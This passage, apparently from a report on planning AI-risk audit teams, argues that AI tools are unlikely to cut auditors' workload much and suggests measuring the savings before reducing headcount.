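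Checking the findings of AI tools could take a long time. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach found their AI agents' analysis much less reliable than a human researcher's, and if an auditor reports a false finding, the board may not listen to them again. Auditors also have to interview staff, judge whether a test was hard enough, and persuade reluctant managers to hand over records. AI tools can help auditors prepare for these tasks but are unlikely to shorten them much.

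AI could also create more work for auditors. If evaluators use it to run ten times as many tests, auditors have ten times as many results to consider. A company that writes software faster with AI will probably change its safeguards more often, and each change is another chance for someone to switch off a monitor by mistake.

Many audit teams don't seem ready to audit AI risks. SecurityInformed (2025) reports on a survey by AuditBoard in which, even among the respondents classed as pioneers, the most advanced group, only 28% were confident that their teams could do this effectively. AuditBoard sells audit software, so it has a reason to emphasise such gaps.

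For these reasons, it seems unwise to cut a new team's headcount because of expected savings from AI. The head of audit could first measure the savings by having one auditor check a release by hand and another check it with AI tools, then comparing their hours and the faults each missed. If the tools save time, the best use of it might be to examine more releases. In the example, a 10% saving on the process plan would free 980 hours, enough for one full release audit and one more governance audit.
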